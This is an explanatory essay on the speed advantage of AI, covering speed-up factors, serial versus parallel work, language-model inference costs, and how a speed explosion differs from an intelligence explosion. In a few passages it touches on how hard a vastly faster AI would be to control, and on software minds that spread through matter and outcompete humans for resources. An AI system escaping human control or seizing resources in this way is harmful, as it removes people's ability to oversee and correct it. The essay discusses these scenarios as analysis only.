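# The speed advantage of AI, and how a speed explosion differs from an intelligence explosion

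## What does it mean for a machine to think faster than a person?

The speed advantage of AI is a machine's ability to do a piece of thinking in less time than a person would need. Computers have always done arithmetic faster than people, but the term also covers tasks such as reading a report, planning an experiment, or looking for a proof. A machine with this advantage need not be cleverer than a person, but it gets more thinking done in the same amount of time.

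A fast machine might use its extra time to help design faster machines. If those machines then did the next round of design work more quickly, each round would take less calendar time than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this hypothetical loop a speed explosion and discusses it alongside an older and better-known idea, the intelligence explosion.

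The older idea, the intelligence explosion, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

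Good's argument turns on how well the machine thinks. To see what speed adds, it helps to have a way of measuring it.

### The speed-up factor and subjective time

Suppose a lawyer needs eight hours to check a long contract, and a machine does the same check to the same standard in five minutes. The machine is 96 times as fast. This ratio, the speed-up factor k, is the time a person takes to do a piece of thinking divided by the time the machine takes to do the same thinking.

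Subjective time is clock time multiplied by k. It measures how much thinking a machine does by how long a person would take to do it. A machine with a k of 96 does 96 subjective hours of thinking, or four days, in one hour of clock time. The word "subjective" implies nothing about whether the machine is conscious or whether the hour feels long to it.

| Speed-up factor k | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one calendar day |
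|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 3.65 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 | about 8.8 hours | about 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | about 2,700 years |

These are full years, including nights and weekends. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a machine that never stops would do a person's year of work in less than a quarter of the time in the middle column, or two hours at a k of 1,000.

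The largest speed multiples come from thought experiments. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does. In a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he supposes that the emulation runs at 10,000 times the speed of the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since each subjective year would take about 32 seconds and a thousand would take just under nine hours.

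To such a mind, the rest of the world would seem nearly still. In Bostrom's example, the emulation running at 10,000 times human speed watches a teacup dropped by a friend fall towards the carpet for several hours, though a one-metre drop would seem to last about 75 minutes. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, are concerned about a million-fold speedup because people would find it very hard to control a system that had so much time to think between their actions.

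A human brain emulation, which nobody has built, makes k easy to define because it would run the same mental steps in the same order on faster hardware, so every kind of thinking would speed up by the same factor. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not retrace the steps of a human mind. The only way to get a k for it is to time it and a person on the same task, and the answer may be large for one task and small for another. If the model cannot do the task to the person's standard, it has no k for that task, however quickly it produces its failed attempt. That is a good practical reason to keep speed and intelligence separate. Chalmers separates them by assumption, so making a system faster and changing nothing else does not count as making it more intelligent.

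### One chain of thought, or many at once

A laboratory that wants more thinking done this year can use faster thinkers or more of them. Serial speed is how quickly one chain of thought can run when each step needs the result of the previous one. Parallel capacity is how much thinking can happen at once, across many copies or processors.

Ronald Rivest (2019) introduced the difference in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, a talk at MIT, by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. They can have two babies in nine months, but adding mothers doesn't shorten the wait for the first one.

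Rivest, a cryptographer, built a computing problem with the same property in 1999. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a very large published number n, and keeps the remainder, then repeats the process with that remainder. If n were only 77, the chain would begin 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. The real puzzle required roughly 80 trillion squarings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019). Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so extra computers would barely speed up the work.

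Rivest meant the puzzle to last 35 years, but it lasted 20. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after three years and three months of computation on an ordinary Intel i7 processor, according to Hackaday's *MIT cryptographers are no match for a determined Belgian* (2019). A few weeks later, a team solved it with only two months of computation, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single job. Both solvers had to work through the same long chain of squarings, but the team was about twenty times faster because each squaring took less time.

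The number n is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can skip the wait and compute the answer quickly. So the serial depth of a job, the number of steps that must happen one after another, can depend on what the solver knows. A slower thinker who finds a better method may therefore finish before a faster one.

Most real work mixes steps that can be done at the same time with steps that must be done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, the solver can fill many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack. The paper calls work like the stack "wide" and work like the hard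 puzzle "deep".

Liu and colleagues' general claim that many important problems are deep rests on a widely held assumption in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are. The assumption is that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no efficient parallel ones. The claim also concerns the hardest cases. As they acknowledge, the cases that come up in practice may have parallel solutions, and many processors working together may reach a good enough approximate answer.

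The total hours of thinking therefore don't show how far any one line of thought has gone. One machine with a k of 1,000 does a thousand subjective years of thinking in a calendar year, and so do a thousand machines with a k of 1 combined. But each of those thousand machines gets at most one year into a line of thought on its own. That limit hardly matters for a large set of easy puzzles, though it could matter enormously for one very deep problem.

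### How a language model produces text

Language models have both kinds of speed, and the two differ quite sharply. A model works in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. With this standard method, a 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 passes through the network, and each pass can begin only after the previous token has been added.

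A transformer, the network design that most language models use, processes all the text it already has in parallel, so reading a long question does not take one pass per token. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps of computation fit into it. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning before it answers, because each new token feeds into the passes that follow. A model that "thinks for longer" in this way is adding serial steps, and how soon it finishes them depends on its output speed, the number of tokens per second it produces in a single reply.

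The delay that a user experiences follows from a simple sum, which *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) sets out:

delay = time to first token + (time per output token × number of output tokens)

With a one-second wait for the first token and a tenth of a second for each token, a 600-token reply takes 61 seconds.

A data centre's total output is different from the speed of each reply. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models produced 168 billion tokens of output in 24 hours in early 2025, or nearly two million tokens per second. The average output speed for each reply was only 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies that about 90,000 replies were in progress at any moment. If DeepSeek had doubled both its machines and its customers, the total would have doubled, but each customer would have waited just as long.

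Total tokens processed can be a misleading measure of speed. In May 2026, Google's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is more than a billion a second, but the total presumably includes text the models read as well as text they write, so it can't be used to work out how fast a single reply arrives.

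Increasing serial speed also reduces parallel capacity on the same chips. On every pass, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that define the network, from its memory. Handling many users' replies in one pass lets them share that fetch, but a fuller pass takes longer, so each user's tokens arrive more slowly. SemiAnalysis measured the effect in *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* (2026), using a recent Nvidia chip and one of DeepSeek's models. When each user received 30 tokens per second, the chip handled 2,207 tokens per second in total, a count that seems to include the users' prompts. At 200 tokens per second for each user, the total fell to 592, and the cost per million tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.06.

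An operator can therefore make a model work faster on each task by running fewer tasks at once, up to a point. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this tradeoff from hardware limits, including how fast chips can do arithmetic and move data. How fast a chatbot answers is thus partly a commercial decision, and the same model could often run faster on the same chips for a customer willing to pay for it.

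### Speed and the forms of superintelligence

In the 1960s, Good distinguished between how fast a machine runs and how much it does in parallel. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's, but estimated that the human cortex has some five billion neurons working at once. Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, but acknowledged that the brain may need so many neurons partly because they are unreliable, and that a machine with reliable parts might need fewer.

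Bostrom's 2014 book used these differences to distinguish three forms of superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds human ability. Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system across many very general fields (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*).

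*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares a better mind to a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Companies show how far the second improvement can go without the other two. A large firm can design every part of a smartphone at the same time, but as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* observes, no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute. Ten thousand average physicists working together probably wouldn't have invented general relativity either. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* makes a similar point about science as a whole, noting that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

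Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence is best suited to different tasks, but that any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. This is a strong claim about speed superintelligence, because it means that a mind no cleverer than a person's could create a much cleverer one given enough time.

If machines can do a researcher's thinking many times faster than the researcher, how much sooner do the results arrive, and how much of the gain is lost waiting for slower processes in the rest of the world? Could faster machines keep producing still faster ones, whether or not they also become more intelligent?

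## What is the argument for a speed explosion?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, made the simplest argument for a speed explosion in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Computers were then doubling in speed about every two years, and people were doing the research behind each doubling. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once computers did the research instead. The question was whether a doubling would still take two calendar years, or two years as measured by the speed of the computers doing the work.

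In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) quotes Yudkowsky's three versions of the trend: computing speed doubles every two years, every two years of work, and every two subjective years of work. These are equivalent as long as people do the work, because a person needs two calendar years to do two years of thinking, but a machine that thinks twice as fast needs only one. So if each doubling depends on the amount of thinking done rather than the date, machines that run on the chips they design will reach each doubling sooner than the last.

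### Adding up the doublings

Suppose the machine researchers start at human speed and take two calendar years to double the speed of their chips. They then move onto the new chips, think twice as fast, and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed while they work on it | Calendar time it takes | Calendar time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
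| 1st | 1 × human | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 × human | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 × human | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 × human | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 × human | about 34 hours | 4 years, less about 34 hours |
| 20th | 524,288 × human | about 2 minutes | 4 years, less about 2 minutes |

The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... calendar years, which add up to four. Each doubling uses half the remaining time, so the total approaches four years without passing it. Every doubling still takes the researchers two subjective years. Twenty doublings take 40 subjective years, about the length of a human career, and make the machines about a million times as fast as a person.

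The table assumes that the researchers work at one speed until a doubling is complete and then jump to the next. If they could adopt every small improvement as soon as they made it, they would get there sooner. Let S be their speed as a multiple of human speed, which is the speed-up factor k treated as something that changes over time. In each calendar year they do S subjective years of thinking. Each subjective year of thinking raises speed at a continuous rate of (ln 2)/2, or about 35%, which is the rate that doubles a quantity in two years. Together these give

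dS/dt = (ln 2 / 2) × S²

where t is calendar time in years. One factor of S is there because each improvement multiplies the speed the machines already have. The other is there because faster machines get through more thinking per calendar year. Starting from S = 1, the solution is

S = 1 / (1 − (ln 2 / 2) × t)

and the bottom of that fraction reaches zero when t is 2/(ln 2), or about 2.9 years. At that moment the speed in the equation is infinite.

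With human researchers there would be only one factor of S, and speed would grow exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so speed would eventually reach any finite level but never become infinite. Growth proportional to S² is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With hyperbolic growth, speed would become infinite after 2.9 years, while exponential growth from the same start would make computers only 2.7 times as fast in that time.

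*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews models in which a quantity grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. Any power above 1, even 1.01, makes the quantity reach infinity in finite time, so the power doesn't have to be 2. With a power of exactly 1, the growth is exponential.

The argument works under weaker assumptions than Yudkowsky's. Suppose each doubling took 50% more thinking than the one before, because the easy improvements ran out. The doublings would take 2 calendar years, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and so on, which still adds up to a finite total of eight years. The total becomes infinite only if each doubling takes at least twice as much thinking as the last. At exactly twice, the extra speed offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is exponential again.

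In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec found a similar threshold. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations take a finite total time. If it is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit. With two subjective years of work per generation, infinitely many generations would take about 3.3 years in the first case. In the second, the machines would need about 29 years to become a million times as fast.

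Damien Sullivan (1998) raised the question behind these thresholds in a mailing-list discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. He pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and saw no reason why a tighter version of that loop would be explosive instead of exponential. The loop is exponential if each year of thinking adds a fixed amount to speed, and explosive if each year multiplies speed by a fixed factor.

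### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on AI since the 1950s, put a related loop into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. The price of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff imagined a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. He thought people could build 10,000 copies of it within about ten years, enough to match the whole community of researchers advancing computer science. With twice the workforce, the price of computing would halve every two years.

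He described the process with two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The symbols mean the following:

- t is calendar time in years.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, as a multiple of its size at t = 0. It starts at 1.
- x is the amount of computing power per dollar, as a multiple of the amount at t = 0. It also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would pay for as much research capacity as the whole human community has.
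- A is the strength of the effect that research has on price. Solomonoff set it to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community that stayed at its starting size would double x every four years.

In words, the community grows faster when computing power is cheaper, and computing power gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. To combine the equations, divide the growth of x, which is A × c × x, by the growth of c, which is R × x. The x cancels, and integrating what is left gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting that into the first equation gives

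dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the community grows hyperbolically, as speed does in Yudkowsky's argument. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff gave that time for three levels of spending. The exact value is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. All three of his figures are slightly too long.

| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact time to infinity |
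|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The errors are about a tenth of a year and don't affect the argument. The budget matters surprisingly little. Cutting it by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because the price of computing keeps falling.

Solomonoff based his own forecast on R = 0.1. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars, so a community of 10,000 such machines would cost 100 billion. After 40 more years of falling prices, the community would cost 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on would buy a tenth of a community per year at the starting price, and infinity would be about 11 years away.

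Most of the growth in this case comes at the end. In the exact solution, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It passes 100 times its original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before its size becomes infinite. By then a dollar would buy roughly 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, an improvement that would take more than 50 years at the old pace. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a larger community can achieve decades of price cuts in a few years.

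These equations describe a population explosion, a loop in which more machine researchers make further machine researchers cheaper. The variable c measures the size of a research community, and x measures how much computing power a dollar buys. Nothing in the equations makes any researcher think faster, so a growing number of machines that always worked at human speed would satisfy both.

Later writers nevertheless credit Solomonoff with the speed argument. Chalmers attributes it to the 1985 paper and mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff "also" discusses what might be called a population explosion. Hutter introduces Yudkowsky's lines as a statement of "Solomonoff's law". Ord credits Solomonoff with a version in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so speed becomes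 infinite after four years. Ord's version is much closer to Yudkowsky's essay than to Solomonoff's equations.

The credit has some basis, because c could also stand for the total amount of thinking the community does in a year. A community of fixed size whose members all thought c times as fast would do the same amount. But the two cases give the same results only if the researchers can divide the work, and some problems, such as Rivest's chain of squarings, can't be divided.

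In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff doubted that scientific output is proportional to computing capacity. He wrote that two scientists working mostly independently do about twice as much as one, but far more if they communicate well, and that people can exchange ideas only slowly, mostly through speech. The parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science, and thought he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community.

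### Speed and intelligence together

Chalmers combines a speed explosion with Good's intelligence explosion. In his example, a machine more intelligent than any person spends two subjective years building a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The generations take the same calendar times as in Yudkowsky's series, so infinitely many occur within four years, and both speed and intelligence rise past every finite level.

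Most of the improvement in this example is in speed. After 20 generations, the machines would be about a million times as fast as the first one but only 6.7 times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale at all. The gains in speed fit all 20 steps into four years. Without them, the steps would take 40 years, and intelligence would grow at a steady exponential rate.

Chalmers's example is also cautious because it keeps the design time fixed at two subjective years, though a more intelligent designer might need less time to build its successor.

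### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Neither Solomonoff nor Chalmers expected anything to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that an infinity like this in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He thought the weak point in his own equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its price had fallen for so long only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but for any after those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

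Chalmers argues that machines can't go on doubling in speed forever under relativity and quantum mechanics, or in any universe with a finite amount of energy. But he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so the process could still raise both speed and intelligence far beyond human levels before it stopped.

Hyperbolic curves have a poor record of predicting dates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population in 1960 and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had already stopped being hyperbolic in the 1970s.

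Sandberg nevertheless defends the use of such models. A hyperbola can describe growth accurately for a long time and still fail before it reaches its infinity. The infinity implies that some factor missing from the equation must take over by then, but we can't tell from it what that factor is or how high the curve will get first.

### What the argument needs

Once the literal infinity is gone, what remains is the claim that machine researchers could become enormously faster in a few years. Four premises support it:

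1. Each doubling of speed costs a fixed amount of thinking, or at least less than twice as much as the doubling before.
2. The improvements raise the serial speed of the researchers themselves.
3. The researchers don't have to wait for anything else.
4. The ceiling on speed is far above the starting point.

The historical trend can't establish that a doubling takes a fixed amount of thinking. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the record so far would be the same whether chips improve with calendar time or with researchers' subjective time, because human researchers have always thought at the same speed. He prefers the second reading because chips get better from research, not just from the passage of time.

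In *Singularity*, the message that began the mailing-list discussion, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that far more people were working on computer hardware than half a century earlier, yet the doubling time had not shrunk to match. He had no figures and asked the list for some. If he was right, one explanation is that each doubling had come to require more thinking. Another is that extra researchers are a poor substitute for faster ones, which would not undermine the speed argument.

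Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument". He conceded that nothing justified the assumption that doublings would go on forever at the same rate. He still regarded the scenario as a minimum, because it left out both gains in intelligence and technologies such as quantum computing. Hanson answered that the scenario might be much too optimistic in other ways, and that it couldn't serve as a minimum until Yudkowsky had dealt with those objections. Hanson was right, because leaving out some sources of growth doesn't produce a lower bound if the remaining sources are overstated. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from hardware trends.

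The premise about serial speed distinguishes researchers who use computers from researchers who run on them. Yudkowsky guessed in a 2008 essay that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, the time between doublings would lengthen from about 18 months to 19. Sullivan had thought the dependence was stronger, and doubted that engineers could have built the chips of 1998 in two years without earlier ones. Either way, using a faster computer doesn't make an engineer think faster. If the engineers were brain emulations running on Intel's chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them, and their research, 64 times as fast.

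Even then, better chips might not mean faster thinkers. Moore's law, the trend behind the argument, concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and extra transistors can be used to run more researchers without speeding up any of them. For emulations, Yudkowsky answers that a brain does a great deal in parallel, so spreading one mind over more processors would make it faster. That works only until everything that can run in parallel already does.

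Yudkowsky gave his emulated engineers robotic hands and sensors that sped up along with their minds, though he called the whole scenario unrealistic. Without such equipment, the engineers would have to wait for factories and experiments that run at ordinary speed, and even a short wait would rule out the infinity. Li and colleagues prove that in the models they study, where better software speeds up research only after a fixed delay, any delay above zero prevents it. Ord reaches the same conclusion for loops that proceed in separate rounds, and thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round can shrink to almost nothing.

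Growth can still be very fast with a delay. Suppose each new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, however quickly the machines design it. The thinking still adds up to less than four years, but manufacturing adds five years over 20 doublings, so a million-fold speedup takes about nine years instead of four. In the later rounds, when thinking takes almost no time, growth is only exponential, but the machines still double in speed four times a year, which makes them 16 times as fast every year.

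A limit on the machines' speed greatly affects how fast they end up but, if it is high enough, has almost no effect on when they reach their final speed. In the original series, without any delays, machines limited to about 1,000 times human speed would reach that limit a day and a half before the end of the four years. Machines limited to a million times human speed would reach theirs two minutes before the end. If the limit were only four times human speed, they would reach it after three years, having doubled in speed twice.

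## How does a speed explosion differ from an intelligence explosion?

Each generation of machines in Yudkowsky's argument thinks faster than the last, but it doesn't have to think better. Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion "logically independent", meaning that either could happen without the other. Their independence depends partly on his stipulation that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence.

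### One explosion without the other

Brain emulations that design their own chips are the clearest example of a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion. After 20 doublings in speed, they would have had far more time to learn than the people whose brains they copy, but their underlying abilities would be the same. Chalmers points out that making an emulation more accurate eventually stops making it more intelligent, so emulation alone doesn't lead to minds above the human level.

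Enhanced human brains could produce an intelligence explosion without a speed explosion. Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion could begin if geneticists or surgeons made people more intelligent and those people then found better enhancements. But he thinks biology would probably limit how fast such brains could run. Each generation would have better ideas than the last, but at roughly the same pace.

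Machines could become more intelligent while thinking more slowly. Suppose each machine spends two subjective years designing a successor that is 10% more intelligent but does twice as much computation for every thought. On the same chips, the successor would run at half the speed. If the first machine thinks at human speed, the first successor would take two calendar years to design, the second four, and the third eight. Ten rounds of self-improvement would take 2,046 years and make the machines about 2.6 times as intelligent, which hardly anyone would call an explosion.

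When both explosions happen together, as in Chalmers's combined example, each gain in intelligence takes less time than the one before. An intelligence explosion doesn't logically require a speed explosion, but it would take much longer without one.

The two loops can also fail for different reasons. A speed explosion fails if each doubling of speed takes too much more thinking than the last. An intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent machine is better at designing intelligent machines by at least a proportionate amount. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point, though the same machines could keep doubling in speed.

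Speed is much easier to measure than intelligence. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning for any given task, but "10% more intelligent" has none until someone chooses a scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion works on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He replies that only scales that roughly match our intuitions about intelligence matter. He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". For example, programming ability could explode if better programmers could always build machines that program better than they do.

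### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter wrote his 2012 paper partly because Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world and asks who would notice if the computers running it became far more powerful. He calls the minds in the simulation insiders and the ordinary people watching from the physical world outsiders.

Hutter uses "speed explosion" more broadly than Chalmers does, to mean any rapid growth in computational resources, whether from faster processors or from more of them. A data centre that doubled its number of chips without making any of them faster would contribute to Hutter's speed explosion but not to Chalmers's. The effect of the extra computing on the insiders depends on how they use it.

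If a whole simulation speeds up evenly by a factor of 1,000, the people inside can't tell that anything has changed. They think 1,000 times as fast, but their clocks tick and their friends answer faster by the same factor. A cup of tea still goes cold after the same number of thoughts, and every other comparison they can make also gives the same result as before. If they had a window onto the physical world, they would see it slow down. If their speed grew hyperbolically, an endless subjective future would fit into a finite stretch of calendar time, and the outside world would eventually appear to stop.

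Chalmers doubts that a real speed-up would be so uniform. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he points out that the insiders' world would probably contain some unaccelerated processes that they could compare themselves with. In Hutter's scenario, for example, the insiders send blueprints for better computers to factories in the physical world. To insiders running at 1,000 times human speed, a chip that arrived three months after they ordered it would seem to have taken 250 years. Chalmers adds that better algorithms would change how the insiders think as well as how fast, and that the insiders might notice this change too.

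If the extra computing goes into adding more insiders, no individual thinks faster. Hutter argues that each mind's intelligence would stay limited because its share of computing is limited, even with better algorithms. A larger society could still produce more inventions per year. It might also count as a single organism more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter thinks this gain in intelligence may not continue as the society grows, and he sees no clear sign that decisions become more intelligent when more people take part in them.

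If no computing power is added, Hutter expects new inventions and fashions but finds an intelligence explosion implausible. Chalmers is right that intelligence could in principle explode without any growth in speed, but Hutter doubts that software improvements alone would be enough.

What the outsiders see depends on where the extra computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. At first, the outsiders can record what the insiders do and replay it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later, their recording equipment becomes too slow, and they can measure only broad physical properties of the machine. The insiders could slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can take in only so much. The insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, which would look like random noise if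 perfectly compressed.

In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency spread through more and more matter. The outsiders then have to compete with the insiders for resources, and probably lose. In both cases, Hutter expects the outsiders to see thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence rise for a while, until they can no longer recognise either.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks in what sense it would then have happened. But outsiders don't need to follow the insiders' thinking to judge its results. For example, people who can't understand a chess program's moves can still see that they have lost. Chalmers expects that even an inward explosion would probably affect the outside world.

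### Speeding up only the thinker or only the world

Hutter also considers what happens when only one side speeds up. Suppose an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, receives one market update per minute and spends the whole minute thinking about it. The table shows what a tenfold speed-up would do.

| What runs ten times as fast | Subjective thinking time per update | Updates per subjective hour | Updates per calendar hour |
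|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 minute | 60 | 60 |
| The agent only | 10 minutes | 6 | 60 |
| The market only | 6 seconds | 600 | 600 |
| Both | 1 minute | 60 | 600 |

A faster agent can think harder about each update, which should improve its decisions. To the agent, though, news now arrives slowly, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking about the same few facts. If the market speeds up instead, the agent gets more information but less time to consider it, just as if the agent had slowed down. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues. If they sped up, you would get more done, until you could no longer read everything they sent you.

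If an agent and its surroundings speed up together, the agent makes the same decisions as before, only sooner. Speeding up therefore improves the agent's decisions only if it becomes faster relative to its surroundings and uses the extra thinking time well.

### Could intelligence stop rising while speed continues?

Speed has physical limits, but intelligence might reach its own limit much earlier. Hutter's simplest example is a world in which the only activity is noughts and crosses. The game has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and no player in that world can be more intelligent than one who follows it. Once players had learned it, faster computers would let them finish more games per second but not play any better, so such a world could have a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion.

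Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computing. Players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Let I be a player's intelligence on a scale where perfect play scores 1. As I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, each improvement is smaller than the last. But if we measure intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead, those scores become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection.

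The players and their games are the same on both scales, so the infinity comes only from the choice of formula. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a player at 0.501 seems only slightly better than one at 0.5, and a perfect player doesn't seem infinitely better than either. Chalmers tried to avoid this problem by insisting on intuitive scales.

For the real world, Hutter relies on a formula that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed as a general measure of machine intelligence:

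Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, which can be any computable situation that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight in the sum. An agent gets a high score by doing well in many different environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess.

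Hutter treats the intelligence score Υ as a number between 0 and 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but agents could get ever closer to its score, as chess players can to perfect play. If so, gains in intelligence would shrink even while computing power kept growing. Hutter notes that a tiny lead might still decide which agents survive.

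This ceiling matters only if humans are already near it. Hutter doubts that they are but can't rule it out. He observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and sees no good reason to think humans are near the ceiling. Chalmers agrees that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to a limit. If it had, later machines would differ from humans mainly in speed and in how much information they had. Outsiders could then understand a recording of them played in slow motion.

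*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) raises a different obstacle. It ranks idealised agents by the ordinals they know about, which are numbers that continue counting beyond the finite ones, and proves that an agent that knows certain things about another agent must rank above it. A machine that knew those things about its successor would therefore have designed something less intelligent than itself, and the paper counts this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The evidence is fairly weak, because a real designer may not know its machine that well. The ranking also doesn't measure how quickly an agent thinks, so it gives no reason for machines to stop getting faster.

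### When more speed gives a better answer

Speed and intelligence are harder to separate in anytime algorithms, which are programs that improve their answers for as long as they run. For example, a chess program might search for one minute before each move. On a chip twice as fast, it examines twice as many positions in that minute, so it will often play better with the same code.

One way to test whether a chess program has become more intelligent on a chip twice as fast is to give it two minutes on the old chip for every minute on the new one. If it chooses the same moves, the new chip has only made it faster. The extra time has to match the difference in chip speed. With unlimited time, even a crude program that checked every line to the end would play perfect chess, so it would score as highly on the test as the best program in the world.

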